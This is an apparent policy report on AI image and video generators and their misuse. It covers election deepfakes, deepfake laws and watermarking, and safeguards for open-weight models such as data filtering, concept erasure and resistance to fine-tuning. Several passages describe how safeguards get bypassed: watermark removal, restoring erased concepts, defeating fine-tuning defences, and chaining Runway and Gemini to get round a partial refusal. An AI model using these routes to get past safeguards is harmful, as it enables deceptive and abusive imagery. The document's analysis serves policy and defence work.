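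OpenAI's improvement was narrower than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now draws cartoons when users ask for scenes of election interference or pictures that may discourage voting. Eight days later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new generator produced images supporting false claims about candidates in 80% of test cases. Both can be true, because a picture of a candidate taking a bribe doesn't show election interference and so may fall outside the cartoon rule. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

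### Technical limits or company policy?

Most of the differences between these products seem to reflect company policy, since OpenAI had the technology to draw cartoons long before October. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "fictional" watermark and refused to remove it, but the fast version removed it on request. OpenAI has since fixed that inconsistency.

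Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content* describes a study of how three generators handled politicians around the 2024 election. One did nothing, one blocked prompts that contained politicians' names, and one rewrote prompts to avoid the names. Two weeks before the vote, one of the three went from no moderation to blocking nearly every image of a politician, and never announced the change. The underlying paper, Greene et al. (2025), notes that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates in the month before the election. X, by contrast, had launched a generator with few restrictions that August. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), a former head of information integrity at Twitter asked why anyone would do that two and a half months before a major election.

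Companies can block all pictures of politicians, but they are bad at blocking only the deceptive ones, because a satirist and a liar may type the same prompt. A list of banned names stops both. Such a list would also have blocked advertising by Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York, which used AI to show him operating a subway train and washing windows at a great height. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) described the glossy style as immediately recognisable as AI.

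Partly refusing a request can be worse than refusing it outright or fulfilling it. When the Brennan testers asked for someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave the image to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. A hosted service's layered safeguards all belong to one company, and nothing requires another company's filter to be as strict.

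OpenAI's cartoon rule avoids much of the problem because it doesn't require judging what the user intends. Few people mistake a cartoon for evidence, and political satirists have drawn cartoons for centuries. Film-makers who want a realistic scene of ballot fraud for a thriller, and election offices that want one for a training slide, can't get it, but they still get a usable picture. Extending the rule to every false scene involving a candidate would catch more lies. It would also rule out photorealistic satire on that service, and much modern satire depends on looking almost real.

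### Why California's laws failed

Legislators have the same difficulty, and American courts have been unforgiving about it. The leading case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, posted an imitation of a Harris campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which a cloned voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk reposted it without the label, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws against deceptive election content, and Kohls sued.

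The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who shared the content. For 120 days before an election, it banned knowingly or recklessly distributing "materially deceptive" pictures, audio or video of candidates, election officials, ballots or voting machines. Content about a candidate was covered only if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received banned content could sue. Judge John Mendez suspended almost all of the law in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

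AB 2839's breadth was a large part of the problem. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Defamation law punishes some lies, but it strictly limits who can sue and what they must prove. AB 2839 let strangers sue and required only likely harm to a candidate's prospects, which most political satirists intend to cause.

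The law permitted satire if it carried a label. But the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls said that this would have filled his whole screen. A label that prominent spoils the joke. Courts are more tolerant of disclosure rules that are modest and apply to campaigns. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices still upheld a rule requiring advertisements to name their sponsors. California has a separate law, AB 2355, that requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, and Kohls didn't challenge it.

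The second law, AB 2655, failed because it regulated platforms. It required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and X joined the case against it. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he didn't need to decide whether it also violated free speech. Since Section 230 overrides state law but doesn't bind Congress, a federal removal rule like the one for intimate images could avoid this objection, though it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

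Hawaii's law, which a federal court also blocked, applied from February of an election year until the general election and carried criminal penalties. Minnesota's law, which has lasted longer, covers only fakes that appear to be authentic records of what a person said or did. When Kohls challenged it, the courts held in 2025 that his labelled parodies didn't meet that definition, so he had no standing to sue, and they didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Their reasoning protects Kohls, but it may not protect someone who reposts his video without the label, as Musk did.

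The safest target for a law is probably false information about voting itself. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it didn't doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That description fits a fake notice that a polling station has moved, but not a picture of Harris in uniform. Such a law wouldn't need to mention AI. Fisher and colleagues recommend the same approach for platforms' own rules, arguing that platforms should judge content by the harm it does, whoever or whatever made it.

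OpenAI supports a broader federal bill, S. 1213, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill puts the duty on whoever distributes a fake, not on the company whose generator made it, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it. The term "materially deceptive" is also open to the dispute that California lost, although the bill exempts satire.

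Any of these rules would affect political campaigns. *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-made material in the 2026 election cycle, most of which didn't disclose it. The ads' subjects show how hard it would be to separate satire from deceptive fakes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Most viewers would take the board game as a joke, but a scene of a candidate at an expensive dinner could easily pass for a real event.

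### Marking every AI picture

A different approach is to mark all AI output and let viewers judge it, so nobody has to decide which pictures are satire. Two kinds of machine-readable mark are in wide use, and OpenAI now applies both.

The first is a hidden watermark, which changes the picture itself too slightly for people to notice. In a simple version, the program assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel according to a secret random pattern. It brightens each +1 pixel by one step out of 255 and darkens each −1 pixel by one step. To check a picture, a detector measures each pixel's brightness relative to the picture's average and calculates:

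score = average of (relative brightness × secret pattern)

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For a typical picture with a million pixels, chance moves the score by only about 0.05 in either direction. The mark raises it by 1, far more than chance would explain. If someone crops away three-quarters of the picture, chance moves the score by about 0.1, so the mark should still be obvious. But the detector has to know which part of the pattern to compare with the remaining pixels, and cropping, resizing or rotating the picture disrupts that alignment. More advanced watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, therefore use neural networks trained to find the signal after such edits.

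The second kind is an attached record of where the picture came from. The main standard is C2PA, which is backed by a coalition of companies. The generator's software calculates a fingerprint of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the fingerprint in a record with details such as the tool used, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches it. The record can hold more information than a watermark, but it is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot doesn't copy it.

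Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made pictures, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and Jarovsky notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

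Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when a picture is a deepfake. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works, they may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which burdens comedians less than California's requirement for very large lettering. But the Act doesn't count private individuals as deployers, so a voter who posts a fake from a personal account has no duty to label it.

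### Do the marks survive?

OpenAI says SynthID can survive screenshots and other changes. This is believable for ordinary changes, which designers train watermarks to withstand, but deliberate removal is harder to resist. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked pictures, then used a generator to remove it. The pictures looked much the same afterwards, but the tested watermarks were largely gone. Similar treatment defeats the perturbations that artists use to protect their work.

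Attached records often disappear without anyone trying to remove them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

A surviving mark is also useless if nothing checks for it. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in their pictures and to offer the public free detection tools. Yet *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't check for the marks. In the Brennan Center's earlier tests, chatbots had labelled AI pictures as real, even ones they had made themselves, and sometimes credited them to real photographers. Norden says only Gemini did better after the law took effect, because it read the attached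 data and its answers noted what the data couldn't show.

He also points out that the law doesn't require one company's tools to read another's marks. OpenAI's adoption of Google's watermark is a step towards a common system, but OpenAI's public checking tool looks only for watermarks that OpenAI added. A voter who suspects a picture is fake may therefore have to check it on several websites, which few will do.

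A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the picture, the mark survives, the platform reads it, and the platform displays the label. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of AI pictures would be labeled. Models that apply no marks, which anyone can run at home, would reduce that share further.

### What labels do to belief

Incomplete labelling matters because viewers also draw conclusions from a missing label. Suppose 30 of 100 political pictures in someone's feed are AI-made, and 12 of those are labelled. Of the 88 unlabelled pictures, 18 are AI-made. An unlabelled picture is a little more trustworthy than it was when nothing had a label, but someone who takes a missing label as proof that a picture is real will be wrong about one time in five. The 18 are likely to include the worst fakes, because people who set out to deceive have the most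 reason to remove the label.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, found signs of this in a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Participants judged true and false claims that came with either AI-made or human-made pictures. As intended, people found false claims less credible when the AI picture beside them had a label, but they also became less willing to believe true claims with labelled pictures. When some pictures had labels, people also found false claims more credible if they came with an unlabelled picture made by a human.

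That last result is a problem for using labels against political fakes, because a common kind of visual lie is a real photograph with a false caption. Such a photograph carries no AI label, and labels on other pictures may make it more convincing. The loss of belief in true claims would also affect newspapers that illustrate accurate stories with generated images.

Even a label that people believe may not undo the effect of a fake video. In experiments published in 2026 as *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who received a warning and said they believed the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. The effect could be smaller in an election, because voters usually know something about a candidate already,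 while the participants were judging a stranger they knew nothing else about.

Some people don't care whether a picture is real. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an image of a crying child got millions of views even when people had questioned its origin, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). Amy Kremer, a Republican official who had shared it, wrote that she didn't know where it came from and that it didn't matter. A label can't correct a false belief these viewers never held, and the picture works for them more like a cartoon than evidence.

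Marks are still useful because they help journalists and platforms investigate a picture quickly without restricting anyone's satire. The same kind of record can also help show that an image is real. Some cameras and phones now sign a photograph when they take it, which could help a reporter with genuine footage of a politician's crime answer the claim that it is a deepfake. But a source who wants to stay anonymous might have to remove that record and lose this benefit.

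### Have fakes changed votes?

*Don't Panic Yet*, an evidence review written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, but it considers the fears about elections overblown so far. People don't have more time to look at false content when it becomes cheaper to make, and most voters are hard to persuade with any kind of message.

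Experience in 2024 mostly fits that view. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* cites a study that found AI-made images spread less than traditional memes. It also points out that prominent people can spread falsehoods without AI. Trump repeatedly said in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and in October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

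Older methods of faking images and video still work too. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* describes a viral video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, that was doctored without generative AI to make her seem drunk. Even a perfect restriction on AI generators would leave that method available, so it would prevent less harm than the number of AI fakes it stopped would suggest.

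However, the evidence couldn't easily reveal a small effect. If 400,000 of an election's 4 million voters saw a fake and one in 200 of them switched from one candidate to the other, those 2,000 people would move the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect the change. It could affect the result only in an extremely close race, but such races do happen.

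The 2026 midterms don't settle the question. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about them by 26 October, but some of those claims had nothing to do with AI, and neither this count nor the Brennan tests measure how many voters saw a fake or changed their minds. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. This suggests a newer danger, because a voter who doubted the video and asked a chatbot could have been told that its claims were true. Better checking by those chatbots would address this without restricting anyone's speech.

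Weak evidence of harm is a poor basis for a broad ban. In an American court, the government has to justify restricting speech, and as policy, a ban would certainly suppress satire for a speculative benefit. Weak evidence is less of an objection to measures that barely affect honest users, such as rendering scenes of ballot fraud as cartoons. Helping election offices restricts nobody. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met days before the midterms wanted more resources and expertise for the officials who have to respond to AI.

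A realistic fake picture of a named poll worker stuffing a ballot box could put that person in danger even if it changed no votes. In the Brennan Center's regular polls, around 30% of election officials say that someone has threatened, abused or harassed them because of their work. A law against such pictures could cover only those that falsely show a recognisable private person committing a crime. That would be close to existing defamation law and would leave jokes about candidates alone.

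## What can be restricted once a model's weights are public?

OpenAI can render a requested scene of ballot fraud as a cartoon because it receives the request and runs the model. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else can refuse the request, and the user has no account for a provider to close.

The model's licence still applies when people run it on their own computers, but it is hard to enforce. The developer would have to learn that somebody had broken the terms, identify that person and sue. A generated picture doesn't show who made it, and a licence is unlikely to deter a student who is willing to harass a classmate. An effective restriction has to apply to the model before its release, or to the sites and services through which most people get it.

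### Stable Diffusion and its licence

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator. Users had to give an email address, explain what they wanted it for and wait for access, and OpenAI filtered both prompts and pictures. The researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, who criticised both OpenAI and Stability AI that autumn, knew of no clear case of anyone making DALL-E 2 produce particularly offensive pictures.

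Stability AI's comparable model, Stable Diffusion, followed in less than five months. The company planned to release the weights on 22 August to people who had applied and given a reason, but someone leaked them online a few days earlier. After that, the application process no longer controlled who had the model, and anyone who had it could switch off the filter that came with it.

The licence was more ambitious. It let people modify Stable Diffusion and sell what they made with it, but prohibited uses including exploiting minors, harassing people and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to pass on the same restrictions. As written, the licence prohibited many of the worst uses while still allowing harmless ones, such as making birthday cards.

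Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point to an earlier failure with datasets, which people received under non-commercial licences and then re-released in commercial products. As copies spread, nobody is clearly responsible for enforcing the terms.

A licence may still be useful against businesses. A company that runs an undressing site has customers and a bank account, so it is easier for a developer to find and sue than a student is. But developers often leave this use out of their licences. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models, and only five had licences that mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery.

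### Which models people use for sexual video

Those ten families were all the general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that were released in 2024 or later and had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month. To find out which of them people used for sexual deepfakes, Kamachee and colleagues searched for each family's name in six Reddit communities, three of them devoted to sexual AI content, and counted the results. They also counted models and videos on Civitai, and models on a site that archives Civitai's files. They then compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

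| Model family | Reddit results (other / sexual) | Models on Civitai and the archive (other / sexual) | Videos on Civitai (other / sexual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |

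Two model families account for about 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities, and Wan alone accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. But Wan also accounts for 91% of the other videos there, so its lead mostly reflects its general popularity. The concentration matters more than the difference between those shares, because if a few developers supply nearly all the models people use, their decisions before release affect nearly every user.

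The Reddit figures are less precise than they appear, because "Wan" and "Cosmos", another of the families, have other meanings and people can mention a model without using it.

The study also measures all sexual content, not just content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues chose this proxy because searching for real abuse would raise legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that it includes cartoons, though none of the ten families seemed to be used disproportionately for those. A bigger problem is that it includes realistic videos of people who don't exist, so a model could have a high count even if it is rarely used against real people.

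For comparison, they ran the same Reddit search in November 2025 for Grok Imagine, a hosted generator whose owner deliberately allows sexual video. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, which was only 0.58 times its share of the other results. The same ratio was 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, lower than the table implies but still well above Grok's. A few weeks later, people were using Grok to undress women in pictures on X, at a peak of 7,751 sexualised pictures an hour. Hosting a generator lets a company refuse such requests but doesn't ensure that it will.

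Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train a realistic video generator without effectively filtering out sexual content, add no other lasting safeguards and then publish the weights. Of the ten developers they studied, only two said they had filtered sexual material from their training data, and none reported testing what happened when someone fine-tuned the model for abuse. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one brief reply.

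At least one American state, Arkansas, has a law (passed in 2025) that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Like the EU's ban on nudification tools, the law raises the question of how much a developer can reasonably do about an open model it no longer controls.

### What sharing sites can take down

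Model-sharing sites can at least stop offering harmful models. *Monet*, which compared the sites' written policies, also counted the models that appear to break them. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites using 99 keywords from the policies, then used GPT-5 to review each model's title, tags, description and sample pictures. They identified 23,947 models, published between October 2022 and May 2026, that advertised a service at least one site forbids or restricts.

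Of these models, 75.74% offered sexual or nude content and 37.85% offered material that infringes intellectual property, such as images of well-known characters. Many offered both. About 95% were adapters rather than whole models. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, 58 were for spam and deception, and 20 were for political misinformation.

The last two numbers don't mean that such fakes are rare, because an ordinary model can make a false menu or a fake polling notice without an adapter. Sharing sites can therefore act against sexual adapters and adapters that copy characters, but can do almost nothing about deceptive food photos.

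The total of 23,947 includes models that make drawings of invented adults, which are legal in many countries, because a model counted as harmful if it broke any one site's rules. It also counts versions and copies separately, so the number of distinct models is lower. The search used words such as "NSFW", so its results can't be used to estimate what share of all models is harmful. It also missed models with vague descriptions written to hide their purpose, so the total underestimates how many models break some site's rules. In a sample of 500, GPT-5's classifications matched those of human experts 90% of the time.

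A description shows only what a model's maker advertises, so Wang and colleagues tested what 170 of the models could do. An AI judge scored the harmfulness of their pictures from 1 to 5. Pictures from the general models on which the specialised ones were based averaged 3.07. The specialised models' pictures averaged 3.42 on the kind of harm they advertised, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended. This surprisingly small increase suggests that removing specialised models would leave much of the ability to make harmful pictures in place. But the test used generic prompts, so it couldn't measure how well an adapter of a real person reproduces that person's face, which is the main thing such an adapter adds.

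Models removed from one site can also remain available on another. On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, copies of a huge number of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. April 2025 was the busiest month in the dataset, and nearly half of that month's models were copies the archive added on 24 April. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

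Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, though it may have been archivists saving files rather than makers moving to another site. The May figure also covers every category of restricted model, so it doesn't show whether any particular rule worked.

Altogether, 40.76% of the models were copies that sites had taken from one another. The archive held 8,318 models, and 997 of these (11.99%, or about 4% of all the models in the study) were still available there after disappearing from Civitai. The study doesn't report how many banned models the archive failed to save, so these figures don't measure how often bans fail.

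The same problem arose in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, also banned models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbade sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

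The copying could be disrupted because the archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere and, for the models in the study, the copies on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections holding those copies had no description or an empty one, so moderators would find them hard to identify by reading. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that a second site can recognise a file even if its uploader renames it. This would catch exact copies easily, but a simple fingerprint changes when somebody alters the file.

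Sites could also examine a model's weights. Moderators can't lawfully test whether a model makes child abuse images by generating them, so *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) studies ways, without generating any images, to assess whether a model has been specialised for harmful uses. The weights contain traces of the training material, which a program may be able to recognise even if the uploader hasn't described the model.

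Some of these models now also run on company computers. Runware, which sells access to image models over the internet, offered 3,928 of the models in *Monet*. This makes the models easier to use, because customers don't need to download anything, but Runware can also check and refuse requests, like any other company that hosts models.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer has the most control before release. It can, for example, remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model never learns to make them well. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after training the first versions on largely unfiltered web pictures.

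*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. Version 1.4 made 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, made 417. Filtering therefore removed about half of these pictures, but training the new model took 150,000 hours of processor time.

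What people did with the models differed far more. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions on Civitai and published the ratio of sexual to other models, from which the last two columns below are calculated.

| Generation | Sexual models | Other models (approximate) | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 900 | 17% |
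| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for filtering, and the halved share of sexual models supports them. But people also made about 80 times fewer non-sexual models with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 than with the first generation, so most of the fall in sexual models came from people avoiding that version. Users complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities, artists' styles and nudity, and the older version was still available. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual material for Stable Diffusion XL, though it didn't document what it had filtered.

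Filtering can also fail because a model that has learned to draw both nudity and children may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested whether this would work in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025).

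The researchers first tried more than 20 ways of automatically finding pictures of children. The best found about 94% of them. In a dataset of a billion pictures, 7% of which show children, it would miss more than 4 million. It also discarded many pictures without children. In one collection, it removed 27% of the pictures, although only about 7% showed children.

They then trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them with images of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for abuse material. Filtering made these images somewhat harder to get from an unmodified model, but it gave no lasting protection if people could fine-tune the model, and even a filter that found every child would not have changed this.

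The filter also affected harmless pictures. The models became worse at drawing playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women. Removing all people from the training data would be more thorough. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier generator whose developers did this, and which couldn't be prompted to draw people. Such a model can't make fake nudes of real people, but its usefulness is limited because it also can't illustrate most stories.

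### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure starts with a finished model, so it costs much less than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues proposed the best-known method, which needs no pictures, only a short description of what to remove. It reverses the guidance that normally steers a picture towards its prompt. From the original model's predictions without a prompt (u) and with the unwanted concept as the prompt (c), the program calculates a target on the opposite side:

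target = u − η × (c − u)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the original model predicts 4 without a prompt and 6 for "Van Gogh". With η at 1, the target is 2. A second copy of the model then trains to reach such targets, which it does by reducing this error:

error = average of (new prediction for the concept − target)²

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the objective in this form. The average covers many half-finished pictures and noise levels. After training, a request for Van Gogh's style steers the new model away from it, and the user can't turn this off as they could a separate filter.

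The developer also has to choose which parameters to change. Changing only the parts that connect the prompt to the picture removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentions him and leaves other painters' styles mostly intact. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed other parts, because a model can produce a nude picture even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity. Changing those parts has a broader effect, and when they tried it on Van Gogh, it also removed some features of his style from images in other artists' styles.

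People can often restore an ability that has been erased from a model. Researchers have shown this many times since Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users couldn't get round the erasure even if they had the weights.

Erasure also damages related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion with 5,056 prompts for everyday objects, such as "a small red wooden car". Before erasure, the requested object appeared in about 92% of the pictures. Afterwards, objects that the methods were supposed to keep appeared in only 53% to 68%, while objects that they were supposed to remove still appeared in 23% to 35%.

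Erasing a concept did the most damage to closely related concepts. Erasing "red car", for instance, made the model worse at generating red buses, yet erasing "vehicle" often left it able to generate cars. Erasure could also move attributes to the wrong object. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. These tests used ordinary objects and an old model, so the percentages may not apply to nudity in a new one. But nudity is also closely related to images that people need, such as classical statues and medical illustrations, and a developer should test those before release.

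Newer erasure methods do less damage to a model's other pictures. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measured how far those pictures drifted from the originals after Snoopy, the cartoon dog, was erased. The new method caused less drift than an earlier method, with 4.43 instead of 5.72 for Mickey Mouse and 1.95 instead of 2.32 for ordinary dogs, and it made Snoopy slightly harder to produce. When erasing both Snoopy and Mickey, however, it removed Mickey less thoroughly than the earlier method. A developer with a long list of characters to erase can expect more such compromises.

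Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, make the compromise explicit. They give the program two goals, erasing one concept and preserving the rest, and a limit on how much each small change may harm the second goal:

maximise: progress in erasing, minus a penalty for large changes

subject to: loss of other abilities ≤ tolerance

If a change would exceed the tolerance, the program removes enough of it to stay within the limit. With a tolerance of zero, the program may be unable to erase anything, because almost every useful change slightly harms something else. Fan and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on Flux, a recent image model, and on video. Video is harder because a concept has to stay erased from frame to frame. One earlier method often removed the main subject along with the unwanted content, and another produced clips with almost no movement.

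### Making harmful fine-tuning harder

Because people can retrain a model after erasure, some researchers try to make that retraining fail. Before release, the developer simulates fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the parameters so that this training makes little progress. It is hard to do this without also obstructing harmless fine-tuning, such as training the model to make better pictures of cows.

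*GIFT* (2025) trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning while staying useful for safe concepts. It reports success at both in tests on objects, art styles and sexual content, with stronger resistance than earlier methods. Kamachee and colleagues report that the model withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual material and could still learn from harmless pictures. *Patronus* (2025) builds a defence against unsafe requests into the model and also tests it against fine-tuning. It reports that harmless pictures stayed intact, with false alarms in about 1% of cases.

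Creţu and colleagues suggest that such defences should make modifying a model for abuse take about as much effort as training one from scratch. By that demanding standard, 2,500 steps is a short delay. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four such defences in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that the protection weakened or vanished when conditions differed from those the developer had planned for.

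A developer can learn something about these weaknesses by releasing a model in stages, hosting it first to see how people misuse it and adding safeguards before publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the reports for any of the ten video model families. Staged release would delay a large company somewhat, but it would be a heavier burden for a university group that can't afford to run a hosted service.

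### Is a partial barrier worth having?

One answer to these leaks is to stop publishing capable models. In September 2022, US Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to restrict access to open generative models because people had used Stable Diffusion to make degrading pornography. Ryan Khurana, who worked for a generative AI company, replied in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Like Andrew Ng, he argued for punishing the user, except where somebody had built the tool to cause harm. He wrote that cheap access had already led to many new products within two months and would help marketing, visual effects, games and scientific research. It also let people without much money or computing power compete with large firms.

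Casper and colleagues took nearly the opposite view at the time. They weren't convinced that general image generators had any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment, and they didn't think that justified the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. In the later study, Kamachee and colleagues, including Casper, took a milder view. They accepted that open models spread power more widely and make independent safety research possible, and they argued for safeguards rather than a ban on release.

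Another objection to safeguards that people can remove is that anyone who wants to abuse a video generator will use an unprotected one that is already available, such as Wan, so a more careful developer gains little by weakening its own model. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many offenders are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up when a tool is hard to find. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find pirated copies.

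The comparison supports the idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it's less helpful for estimating how much. Someone who can't find a pirated film can easily buy it, while someone who can't find an undressing tool has no lawful substitute and may either give up or search harder.

The disagreement depends on how easily people can get a model that has been retrained to remove its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people would make a sexual fake of somebody they know if it took one minute, 100 would still do it if it took an evening of following instructions, and only 5 could retrain a protected model themselves. Protecting the model would then prevent 995 fakes, unless one of those five publishes a retrained version and somebody else builds an app with it. The other 995 people could then make their fakes in a minute. Safeguards inside the weights therefore achieve little unless sharing sites,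 app stores and hosting companies also make the retrained version hard to get. The EU's rules help by making anyone who deliberately strips an open model's safeguards liable as its maker.

Evidence from still-image models supports the sceptics. Among the models in *Monet* that disclosed their origins, about four in five descended from Stable Diffusion models that Stability AI had released by mid-2023. Kamachee and colleagues argue that early releases shape people's habits for years. That is a good reason to be careful with the first capable model of its kind, but also a reason to expect little from later developers' precautions unless their models are so much better that people stop using the old ones.

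Video is at an earlier stage. People moved to Wan because older generators made worse clips, and many will presumably move again when a better model appears. If that model's training data is well filtered and the model resists retraining, people who want abusive clips will have to accept lower quality or put in considerable effort. Without those safeguards, they will get the better quality without that effort, and no later update can change the copies they have already downloaded.

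## Would useful AI development survive such restrictions intact?

A restriction that prevented many sexual deepfakes might still not be worthwhile if it also slowed medicine or robotics. How much it would hinder useful AI depends on which work it affects. Advertisers and film-makers use image and video generators directly. Some scientists use the same mathematics to model weather or proteins. Other developers build products, such as coding assistants, that have little to do with images.

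### What people gain from the tools

Some of the best measurements come from advertising, because advertisers can count clicks. *AI Disguise* studied a display-advertising platform with more than 7,000 advertisers, whose ads appeared over 16 billion times and drew 116 million clicks. Ads with AI-made pictures attracted more clicks than ads with human-made ones, but only if the pictures didn't look like AI. An overview from the Technical University of Munich describes the same pattern and suggests that smaller advertisers benefit, which is plausible because large companies can already afford photographers.

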